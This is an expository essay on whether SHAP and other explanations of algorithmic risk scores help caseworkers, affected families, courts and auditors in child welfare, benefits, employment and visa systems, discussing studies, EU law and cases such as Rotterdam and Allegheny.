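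None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The idea that feedback matters is consistent with the employment-service experiment, where counselors never learned how accurate their assessments were, so a counselor who wrongly lowered the label for a series of graduates could not have noticed the mistake. Wan and colleagues recommend showing counselors their own errors and the model's, and explaining why the model might link college education to higher risk.

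Feedback is harder to arrange in a social agency than in a laboratory, because staff may no longer remember a case by the time its outcome is known. Agencies could instead train staff on old cases, showing them the records, the score and the SHAP values, and then revealing what happened. That would remove the delay, but staff would still learn little from each outcome. Even among children with Douglas County's highest score, most stay at home, so a screener would have to work through dozens of old cases to learn which high scores to doubt.

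## What explanations do for the people who are scored

A parent or benefit claimant has only one score to consider and often knows more than any caseworker about the facts behind it. An explanation could therefore be worth sending to them even if it does little to improve caseworkers' decisions. But the SHAP displays described so far are designed for staff, and the people scored want to use explanations for different purposes.

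| What the person wants to do | What a list of SHAP values offers | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a score exists | Nothing, unless the agency sends it | A notice that a model scored them |
| Check the data | The entries for the factors shown | Every entry the model used, and its source |
| See why the score came out as it did | Each factor's share of the distance from the baseline | The cut-offs, and the agency's reasons for using these factors |
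| Contest the decision | Possible grounds for a challenge | A procedure, and often someone to help |
| Find out what would change the score | No reliable answer | The model's output for a changed entry |

### Learning about the score and checking the data

People cannot ask for an explanation of a score they don't know exists. In Britain, even the employee who handles a request for a Universal Credit advance is not told that a model flagged it, so the claimant has little chance of finding out. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a risk score for welfare applications. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended the program in 2025. A Dutch court had already ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind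 SyRI, another welfare-fraud system, breached the right to privacy. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) read the ruling as confirming the importance of transparency when personal data are involved.

Once people know about the score, SHAP values could help them check the data behind it. Suppose a chart lists four earlier referrals, three of which concerned another family with the same surname. The parent would see the mistake at once, whereas a caseworker might never notice it.

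But the size of a SHAP value does not show how much an error in the records changes the prediction. In the earlier example of a linear model, each referral adds 3 percentage points and the average family has 1.5 referrals. If the records wrongly give a family two referrals instead of none, the SHAP value for referrals is only 1.5 points, which may be too small to make the top ten. Yet correcting the record would lower the prediction by 6 points.

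Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that these explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. For example, learning that a claim would have passed with a slightly lower rent does not help a claimant discover that the agency has the wrong number of children on file.

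People would catch more errors with a plain list of every entry the model used than with a SHAP explanation, and an agency can print that list without SHAP. A list of hundreds of entries could start with those whose correction might change the prediction most. The agency would have to be careful about who receives it, though. Some child-protection tools use the records of everyone in a household, so a list sent to one parent could reveal the other's mental health treatment.

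### What jobseekers and others ask about a score

Researchers at the University of Vienna have studied how laypeople understand a model that Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, planned to use. The AMS algorithm used logistic regression to predict a jobseeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. Staff would have confirmed or corrected each result. The agency piloted the algorithm briefly in 2018 but never put it into regular use.

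*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which researchers explained this algorithm to 30 people, including five jobseekers and five people who worked for the agency or similar institutions. Everyone received the same information, based on a flowchart about a fictional jobseeker called Hannah. Some read it as text, some heard it from a researcher and could interrupt with questions, and others clicked through an interactive version. All participants then judged example cases and explained why the algorithm had ranked a man without care duties above a similar woman with care duties.

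All the participants could say whether they thought the decisions were fair, but those who had struggled with the explanation gave less detailed reasons. A car mechanic called one classification fair "because I was of the same opinion". Larimer County's screeners also gave this reason most often for trusting a score. The mechanic was in the group that read the explanation as text, and that group had the most trouble understanding and remembering it, which is a concern for any agency that plans to explain scores by letter. Nobody listed as looking for work was in the text group, so the study does not show how jobseekers would cope with such a letter.

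Jobseekers tended to focus on what the algorithm would do to people. One objected, "These are just numbers, you don't know the background". A chart of SHAP values would not address this objection, because it would only add more numbers.

Another jobseeker asked, "Do women automatically get less points?" The AMS algorithm compared everyone with a standard group of young men with secondary schooling, so the jobseeker could find the answer directly in its weight for gender. A SHAP chart could understate the difference. Suppose a model adds up separate effects, half of the reference group are women, and being a woman lowers the predicted chance of work by 4 percentage points. SHAP compares each person with the group's average, so a woman's chart would show −2 points for gender and a man's would show +2. The jobseeker would have to compare the two charts to see the full gap.

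For *Information That Matters* (2024), the same group recruited 24 people with no background in algorithms and let them ask their own questions about a system that might affect people like them. Half considered the AMS algorithm and half a health-monitoring wristband. Each person had 30 minutes to question a researcher before deciding, in a simulated public vote, whether to adopt the system. Schmude describes the study in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (2025).

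Participants wanted to know things that existing explanation methods do not cover, such as why anyone intended to deploy the system and how it would affect personal relationships. Those who thought the system was risky asked mainly about intentions and consequences, while those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked. A SHAP chart would therefore be least useful to the people who are most worried. Participants became more confident after hearing the answers, although some found it hard to judge how much they had understood.

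*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need justifications as well as descriptions of the model. A SHAP chart might show a jobseeker that age lowered the prediction by 6 points, while a justification would give the agency's reasons for considering age at all. Huang and Grote also distinguish justification from explaining a single decision, but they apply it to the model as a whole. In their view, experts should establish that a model is reliable, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. This makes sense for accuracy, which nobody can judge from one case. But a claimant may object to the use of a factor such as nationality even if it improves the predictions, and would need to know the agency's reasons for using it in order to dispute them.

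Even true reasons can be useless if they leave out the decision rule. Suppose Sweden's employment service refuses a jobseeker a place on the program described earlier and lists 14 months out of work among its reasons. The jobseeker could check that the figure was correct, but not whether 14 months was too long, too short or irrelevant. To dispute the refusal, they would need the program's limits, which a SHAP chart would not show either.

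### Contesting a decision

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They point out that the person scored has to find the error, whereas developers and agencies have to show that the model as a whole is reliable.

SHAP values can give a parent enough information to dispute a score if the problem is a wrong entry whose effect shows in the chart. They are much less useful if the entries are correct and the prediction is still misleading. Families with identical records get identical charts, so the chart would not support a parent's argument that their child is safer than children in other families with the same record. The parent would have to rely on facts outside the model, and on someone at the agency being willing to consider them.

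Many people would need help to contest a decision based on a risk score. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) describes work with social counselors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the decisions of a welfare-fraud detection system. The researchers first studied what information the counselors needed and worked out what the interface would have to do. They then designed and evaluated rough versions, and later more realistic ones.

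The counselors prioritized information about procedures and tools for exploring the model's predictions. The explanations could help them find grounds for a challenge and discuss a case with a client, and a conversational format let them ask questions flexibly. The counselors also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel. For example, a client suspected of fraud might be distressed to learn that a recent divorce had affected their score more than anything else.

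Schmude, Pahr and colleagues found that contesting a decision is a complex process involving counselors, clients and agencies, and that human intervention remains crucial even with the interface. Their findings concern the interface's design and the process of contesting, and do not establish whether the interface would help clients get more wrong decisions reversed.

People also seem to need more than an explanation. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research on how marginalized communities deal with denials of housing assistance when no algorithm is involved. People needed clear information to contest a decision, but it was not enough, and fear was among the barriers. Throughout the process they depended on support from intermediaries and their communities, and to some extent from administrators. An agency with a limited budget might therefore do more for claimants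 by funding independent advisers than by improving its SHAP charts.

Some problems are visible only across many cases. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts for *Two Means to an End Goal* and distinguished between challenges by individuals and by groups. One parent's chart might show that receiving public benefits raised the score slightly, which is hardly worth an appeal. If an advocacy group could compare charts and outcomes for a thousand families, it might find that the model overestimates risk for families on benefits. SHAP values could be useful evidence for such a group, but only if the agency or the families shared them.

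### Finding out what would change the score

People who read a SHAP chart often look for advice that it does not contain. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people examined explanations of a model that used six factors to decide whether to raise a credit card limit. The explanations were a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the prediction changed as one factor varied. Participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but when they wanted something it did not show, they often made up a plausible answer without realizing it. For instance, a reader of the SHAP chart might decide that increasing a factor with a negative share would improve the result.

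Giving participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells readers when an explanation cannot answer their question, and why, before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this made people significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions, for both the SHAP-type chart and the curve. The same approach might work in a letter. An employment service could print "This does not mean that another course would raise or lower your score" beside the bar for training courses and give a phone number.

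Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes on the model. A parent who disputes a referral could ask what the score would have been without it. For the family in the earlier example, the prediction would drop by at least 16 points, more than the SHAP value of 11.7. The parent would then know how much the disputed referral mattered, which would be useful in an appeal.

Such tests are less useful for planning. In employment services, it may even be unclear which result a jobseeker should want. Under the Austrian plan, people with a medium predicted chance of finding work would have received regular support, those with a high chance would have received less, and those with a low chance would have gone to a different facility. Someone who wanted a training place could have missed out on it by improving their predicted chance.

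### Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer

*From Explaining to Engaging* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 562 people that tested whether they would consider a decision fairer if they could explore the reasons for it. Participants read about a child-welfare case in which an AI system made the decision without human intervention. One version of the explanation was static, another let people reorder the factors behind the decision, and a third let them ask questions.

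Interactivity had no significant effect on how fair people thought the system was or on their willingness to see it adopted. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes toward AI mattered more. However, the participants were reading about a hypothetical case, and parents facing an investigation might value the chance to ask questions much more. Fairness ratings also don't show whether an explanation is useful, because an explanation that helped people notice an unfair decision should lower their ratings.

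Attitudes toward AI also differ between people who receive benefits and people who do not. The Max Planck Society describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, report the first two in detail. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), participants rated whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program that would decide on benefits faster but wrongly reject more claims. In the US survey, for example, the AI might save one week out of eight but make 5 percent more wrongful rejections. Other participants tried to predict the answers of the opposite group.

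| Result (points on the 100-point scale) | US survey | UK survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' preference for AI, compared with non-claimants' | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Non-claimants' average error in predicting claimants' answers | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants' average error in predicting non-claimants' answers | −4.8 | −0.9 |

Non-claimants overestimated how readily claimants would accept AI. In the UK survey, which concerned Universal Credit, they did so even though participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. Knowing a claimant or having received other benefits in the past did not clearly make their predictions more accurate. Claimants' own predictions in the UK were close to correct. The differences are fairly small for a 100-point scale, so many claimants must have been more favorable to AI than many non-claimants. But they suggest that agencies should test explanations on claimants,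 not only on staff or a general sample of the public.

The UK survey also told some participants that claimants could ask for a review if they thought a rejection was unfair. These participants believed that an appeal was possible, but knowing this did not significantly change their preference between the AI and a public servant. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, participants on average slightly preferred the public servant. Neither survey tested explanations, so a good explanation might have had more effect than the right to appeal. Still, seeing how the model reached its result may not change the minds of people who would rather have a person decide.

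### The objection that the score should not exist

Some families object to any use of risk scores. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown and colleagues worked with a child-welfare agency and asked workers and community members about particular design choices for a model. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues report that the participants in Brown's study disliked such models because of concerns about the wider system, including biased workers and data. Stapleton and colleagues ran seven workshops of their own, independently of any agency, and asked whether anyone should use these models at all.

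The study's 35 participants were mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the child-welfare system, and some were both. Of the 32 who answered a survey question about whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, five agreed and eight were neutral. In the same survey, 26 participants said they did not trust child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one said they did.

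Many participants believed that agencies punished families who needed support, and that a model would draw more of these families into investigations. One parent had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. With a model, she said, "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". A SHAP chart might help her in that fight, but it would not make the investigation legitimate in her eyes.

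Participants also disputed what the factors meant. A former foster child who now ran a private child-welfare agency said that six open cases meant the system had failed to help a family six times. "It's measuring the system," the participant said. A SHAP chart would show the same six cases as a reason for the family's high score. Other participants objected to judging parents by their neighborhood, or said that receiving welfare already carried a stigma. A chart with a long red bar for public benefits could make that stigma worse, even if it described the model correctly.

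Some participants thought that models could reduce individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way. Others wanted to use the data differently, for example to evaluate agencies or to help parents disprove false claims about them. Several suggested using models to direct help to families, though some feared that this would lead to more surveillance. Participants also proposed giving money directly to families and abolishing the child-welfare system.

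Participants wanted any model that evaluates families to include data on caseworkers, the people who report families, and the services each family received. SHAP could then attribute part of a score to the agency's actions, such as a long wait for housing support. This would give the parent and the caseworker something to discuss besides the parent's failings, though it would not prove that the wait had put the child in danger.

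The workshops do not show how common these views are. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and an organization for parents with experience of the system, so people with strong objections may have been more likely to take part. They also heard from few former foster children, whose interests can differ from those of parents. In one of the Colorado trials, giving screening teams the score apparently reduced harm to children, which is a serious argument for using it. Parents could accept that result and still object to the surveillance. A SHAP chart cannot answer that objection, because it explains a prediction that they think the agency should not make.

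## Whether SHAP output makes an agency answerable

A parent can complain to the agency about a risk score, but the agency has little reason to change anything unless someone else can force it to. Scholars of government usually describe accountability as a duty to give reasons to someone who can test them and impose consequences, such as a court, a data-protection regulator or a city council. SHAP values can supply some of the reasons, but they do not give a court or auditor the access to the model and records needed to test them, or give anyone the power to order a change.

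### A right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organization for the personal data it holds about them. If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As *The explanation dialogues* points out, the regulation mentions such a right only in its introductory recitals.

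*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score indicated very good credit, which could not explain the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision because it considered that the company had told CK enough, although the company had given her no further information.

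The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used, however complicated the model is. For a profile like CK's, the court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

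A short SHAP table is more concise than a formula, but it may leave out data the model used. A table like Larimer County's shows only ten of 461 factors by default. If the developer samples values for missing factors conditional on the known ones, the table can also attribute part of the score to data the model did not use, so it would not accurately describe how the score was calculated.

SHAP is even less suited to the judges' suggestion about different data, because SHAP values do not show what would happen if an entry changed. To follow the suggestion, an agency would have to rerun the model with the changed entry and report whether the new score crosses a cut-off.

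The ruling also separates the explanation from the data behind it. A parent can use the ordinary right of access to check whether the agency has recorded four referrals correctly, whatever the explanation contains. An agency that sends only the top ten SHAP factors would still have to give the parent the other entries on request.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not say more without revealing a trade secret. The judges decided that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. They also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This part of the ruling may do more for accountability than any requirement about wording, because a court that has the formula and the records can check whether an explanation is true. But the EU ruling came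 more than five years after the Austrian decision in CK's favor, which is too long to wait for someone whose benefits have stopped.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and most of the agencies described so far leave the decision to a caseworker. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. So the more often an agency's staff override a score, the weaker a person's claim to an explanation becomes. An employment service could defend itself by showing that counselors regularly change the model's labels, even if the counselor in the disputed case had accepted the label.

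### The AI Act and its delayed start

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. *Article 86* applies when an organization uses output from certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use AI, notes that this right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services but does not name child-protection screening, so its coverage of that screening is less certain.

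A SHAP chart would provide only a small part of what Article 86 requires, because it describes only how the model reached its score. Suppose a model flags a benefit claim, a caseworker reviews the claim and the agency stops the payments. To explain the model's role, the agency would have to say whether the caseworker saw the score and how staff were supposed to respond to a high one. It would also have to explain the main elements of the decision, which might include a bank statement that the model never used. An agency could probably comply with Article 86 without SHAP values, and sending them to every claimant would not ensure compliance.

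As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed much of the AI Act just before its main start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the requirements for systems on the high-risk list moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The remaining provisions began to apply on the original date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

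Article 86 does not seem to have been postponed, because it is in Chapter IX and the amending text on EUR-Lex postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. But those sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a claimant who relied on Article 86 today might be unable to show that the agency's model is high-risk.

People scored by older models may have to wait even longer. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act generally applies only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but the deadline is 2 August 2030.

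### A benefit formula in an American court

American law has no general right to an explanation of a score, but the due-process clauses of the Constitution require government to follow fair procedures before it takes away benefits a person is entitled to. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula Idaho used to set their individual budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Idaho had cut many of their budgets without telling them why, and it at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the formula was too unreliable and that the people affected had no fair way to challenge its results.

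SHAP values could have improved Idaho's notices by showing which answers on an assessment had lowered someone's budget. They would not have revealed that the formula was unreliable, because SHAP values still add up when a model was built on bad data. The plaintiffs' experts could examine how the state had built the formula only because the lawsuit gave them access to it. The judge could then order the state to act on their findings.

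### Legal experts' opinions of SHAP charts

*The explanation dialogues* comes closest to testing SHAP against the GDPR, although it measures opinions rather than results in court. Nine legal experts, each acting as a bank's internal legal consultant, completed a questionnaire in which they judged explanations of a model's decision to refuse credit to a customer. The researchers also held six interviews.

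Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole. The experts generally thought the chart would not help a customer understand the refusal, contest it or check whether it was lawful. One wrote that it did not seem possible to build a coherent argument from the chart alone.

Eight experts also saw SHAP charts for the individual customer. About as many thought the charts would let the customer contest the refusal effectively as thought they would not. One said that customers would "know where to further inquire". Another comment was that people can contest a decision without understanding the explanation, which is probably right. A large bar for missed payments gives the customer a reason to ask which payments the bank means, even if the customer does not know how SHAP calculated the bar.

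Most of the experts thought the individual charts would not help a customer check that the decision was lawful and fair. In two interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification of the decision.

Six experts saw counterfactual explanations, which are close to what the EU judges later suggested. In a small majority of their answers, the experts rated these explanations suitable for contesting a decision, but the explanations too seemed inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful. For example, a bank can tell a customer that it would have approved a smaller loan without showing that its limit is legal.

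The researchers included one customer whom the model had correctly labeled high-risk and one whom it had wrongly labeled high-risk. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two. This is legally reasonable, since a duty to explain does not depend on whether the decision was right, but it means the experts found the explanation of a mistaken refusal about as satisfactory as that of a correct one.

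The study is small and concerns a bank, so it cannot show whether a SHAP chart would satisfy a court reviewing a benefit decision. Its results suggest that individual SHAP charts have a limited use as a starting point for questions, which the agency would then have to answer in other ways.

### Which hazards an explanation could reduce in Rotterdam

Courts usually consider one person's case at a time, whereas an auditor can examine a whole system. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer et al., 2026) studies a model that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for possible fraud. The model combined many decision trees and used 315 factors. In 2019 the city used it to launch 22 percent of its fraud investigations, although it never officially left the pilot stage.

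Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. That year, the city's Court of Audit reported that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole system and that the welfare department had not been open enough with recipients. In 2023 the news organization Lighthouse Reports published an investigation based on the training data, the model and the code, which the city had agreed to share. The journalists found that the model performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups much more often than expected.

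Buszydlik and colleagues used a method from safety engineering. They mapped who controlled each part of the process, looked for ways this control could fail, and identified five hazards. For each, they asked whether even the best possible explanation could have helped.

| Hazard | What an ideal explanation could do |
|---|---|
| The model uses poor data or inappropriate factors | Prompt officials to reconsider the factors, but not settle which ones are acceptable |
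| Staff cannot interpret or correct the model's results | Help staff and recipients understand the results |
| The city does not tell recipients that a model selected them | Nothing; the city has to tell them |
| Recipients complain late or not at all | Give recipients grounds for a complaint, or show them how to lower their score |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | Nothing useful; officials have to limit repeat investigations |

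They concluded that explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, apparently the difficulty of interpreting results and the problems with complaints. An interpretable model would not have removed all the hazards either. Even a simple regression with 315 factors would have been unreadable for most recipients, and it would have learned from the same records. Some groups were probably overrepresented in those records because officials had used their own judgment to choose whom to investigate.

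SHAP might do somewhat better as a tool for auditors, because revealing a hazard is easier than reducing it. A ranking of factors could have drawn attention to questionable ones. Rotterdam's data scientists calculated such a ranking, though the paper does not say that they used SHAP. A recipient's age at the time of investigation ranked first and the number of missed appointments third, and an auditor could reasonably ask why either should make someone a suspect.

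Bias against single mothers would have been harder to see in a ranking of the model's factors, because it takes about five of them to describe that group. An auditor who checked only pairs would have 49,455 combinations to consider. A simpler test would compare how often the model selected single mothers with how often it selected other recipients. Rotterdam had developed tools to test for unequal effects on different groups, but the people who ran the model never actively used them, and a better explanation method would not have solved that problem.

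The Rotterdam case also shows that counterfactual explanations, which describe how different data would have changed a result, can be hard to use. The researchers found that one common algorithm produced some that changed up to 70 factors. A recipient could do little with a letter that listed them all. An agency might instead report the effect of changing a few entries that the recipient disputes.

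Buszydlik and colleagues worked only from public documents because the city did not agree to an interview. The five hazards are things that could have gone wrong, and another team might have divided them differently, so the figure of two out of five does not measure how useful explanations are in general. The reasons behind the figure are stronger evidence. For example, an explanation of a model's output cannot inform people whom the city has chosen not to notify.

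### Design choices in the Allegheny tool

In 2023, Gerchick and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found similar problems in an outside audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *The Devil is in the Details* argues that many of the choices developers made while building the tool were policy decisions, even though they looked technical.

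Some of the choices concerned data. The county has detailed records about people who have used public services or been in jail, but less information about families who pay for private treatment. Several factors recorded whether someone had ever been in one of these systems, so a parent's past involvement counted permanently. Other choices concerned which outcome the model predicts and how the county turns predictions into labels. For example, a household gets the highest score of any child in it, and the developers had to decide where the high-risk label should start. The auditors showed that such decisions affect which families are labeled high-risk and how large the racial gap is.

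A SHAP list for one family would reveal some of these choices but not others.

| Design choice | Would a SHAP list reveal it? | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that record whether someone has ever been in jail | Yes, if their share is large enough to appear | Publish the full list of factors |
| Fuller records for users of public services | Only partly, because missing private records do not appear | Compare the records available for different groups |
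| Removal from home as the predicted outcome | No | Test the scores against other outcomes, such as injuries |
| The highest child's score for the whole household | No | Recalculate the labels with a different rule |
| The cut-off for the high-risk label | No | Count the families above and below it in each group |

SHAP values don't cover the choice of outcome, the household rule or the cut-offs, because they only divide up a prediction the model has already made. The developers choose the outcome before they train the model, and the county applies the household rule and the cut-offs after the model makes its prediction. A family could therefore receive a correct explanation of one child's predicted risk without learning that a different household rule would have spared them the high-risk label.

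Averaging SHAP values over many families might reveal that records of jail or mental health treatment strongly influence the model, but it would not show whether a different cut-off would treat families more fairly. To find that out, an auditor needs the predictions, each family's group and some evidence of what happened afterwards, but does not need SHAP values.

### When the explainer has a stake in the outcome

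An agency may not want an outsider to find faults in its model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations cannot do what lawmakers expect of them when the organization that provides an explanation and the person who receives it have conflicting interests.

Bordt and colleagues based their argument on the fact that different methods and settings can give different explanations of the same prediction. A complex model has no single correct explanation to compare them with. The organization chooses which explanation to provide, and the recipient cannot check it without access to the model and the data. A regulator with that access can test the model's decisions directly, so it needs the explanation less. Bordt and colleagues accepted that explanations can still be useful when everyone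 wants the same thing, as when developers look for mistakes in their own model.

The model, the reference group and the method of filling in missing factors together determine the exact SHAP values, so an auditor with all three could recalculate them. But the agency normally makes those choices, and the person scored rarely learns what they were. Researchers have also shown that an organization can make an unfair model's explanations look innocent.

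A bank may profit from refusing a customer, whereas most caseworkers want families to do well, so the conflict of interest between a social agency and the people it scores is less obvious. The conflict becomes sharper when someone disputes a decision, because an agency defending itself in court or facing newspaper reports of bias would prefer an explanation that makes its decision look reasonable.

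The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* were less worried. In the questionnaire, they did not indicate that any explanation would create a conflict of interest between the bank and its customer. In the interviews, one saw "conflicts in many dimensions", but opinion leaned slightly against that view, and one participant thought a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve a conflict. These opinions only weakly answer Bordt and colleagues, because the researchers designed the study on the assumption that the bank's explanations were voluntary and truthful.

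The study's researchers see the technical risks as a reason to use explanations carefully rather than abandon them, and suggest that regulation could counteract some of those risks. One interview participant proposed oversight by an independent body. A regulator could, for example, require every employment service to use the same SHAP settings and reference group, and to register them before scoring anyone. This would prevent an agency from choosing the most convenient explanation after a complaint.

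Cryptography might also help. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a way for an organization to prove that it calculated an explanation correctly from a particular model without revealing the model. Yadav and colleagues developed the method for LIME rather than SHAP. Such a proof would reassure a parent that the agency had not invented the numbers, but it would not show whether the score was accurate or the choice of factors justified.

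These replies make explanations safer by giving a regulator, a court or a verification system some control over them. To that extent, anyone who makes them accepts the main point of Bordt and colleagues, that a person cannot rely on an explanation just because the organization with a stake in the decision provided it. The EU ruling similarly lets a court examine material that the company would prefer to keep secret.

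### Disclosure without answers in Canada

An agency can also publish a lot about an interpretable model without becoming more answerable to the people it affects. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how Canada's immigration department sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The system uses a decision tree, which a person can read directly. It can approve a straightforward applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers can refuse an application. The officers do not learn the sorting rules or see the system's analysis.

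The government published an impact assessment and the National Research Council's review of the system. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency but also recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. This is unusually open compared with most agencies discussed so far.

However, much of the published assessment is a form with 65 questions about risks, only nine of which ask for a long written answer. It states that the department has procedures for testing bias and recording changes, but repeatedly notes that the documents are not public, so readers can't see the results of any bias test. The assessment also gives little detail about which factors the system uses or how it measures complexity.

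To see how applicants understood the process, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. About 5 percent were in the three groups of posts that clearly concerned temporary visas. Applicants compared refusals, guessed how much money they needed in the bank and asked whether an American visa would speed things up. One poster asked why C$1,500 was not enough for a layover of about four hours, after a friend who reported having that amount was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds.

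The forum posts are weak evidence about the algorithm. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and people with a disappointing result have more reason to post. Officers made all the refusals, so much of the confusion concerns their standard letters rather than the decision tree. But the applicants were trying to find out why the government had refused them, and they could not learn this from either the published assessment or the review.

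The assessment rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system cannot refuse anyone. Applicants described effects that this rating does not reflect. One was expecting a baby in November and wanted their parents to come and help, but officers had refused an earlier application. A long wait could harm that family as much as a refusal. Das and colleagues point out that the faster route mainly helps people whose applications are already simple.

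SHAP values for the Canadian system would explain why it sent an application down one route instead of another, but not how an officer decided that C$1,500 was too little, since the officer never saw the system's analysis. To answer for that decision, the department would have to state how much money a traveler needs for a four-hour layover and give the applicant a way to challenge the officer's judgment.
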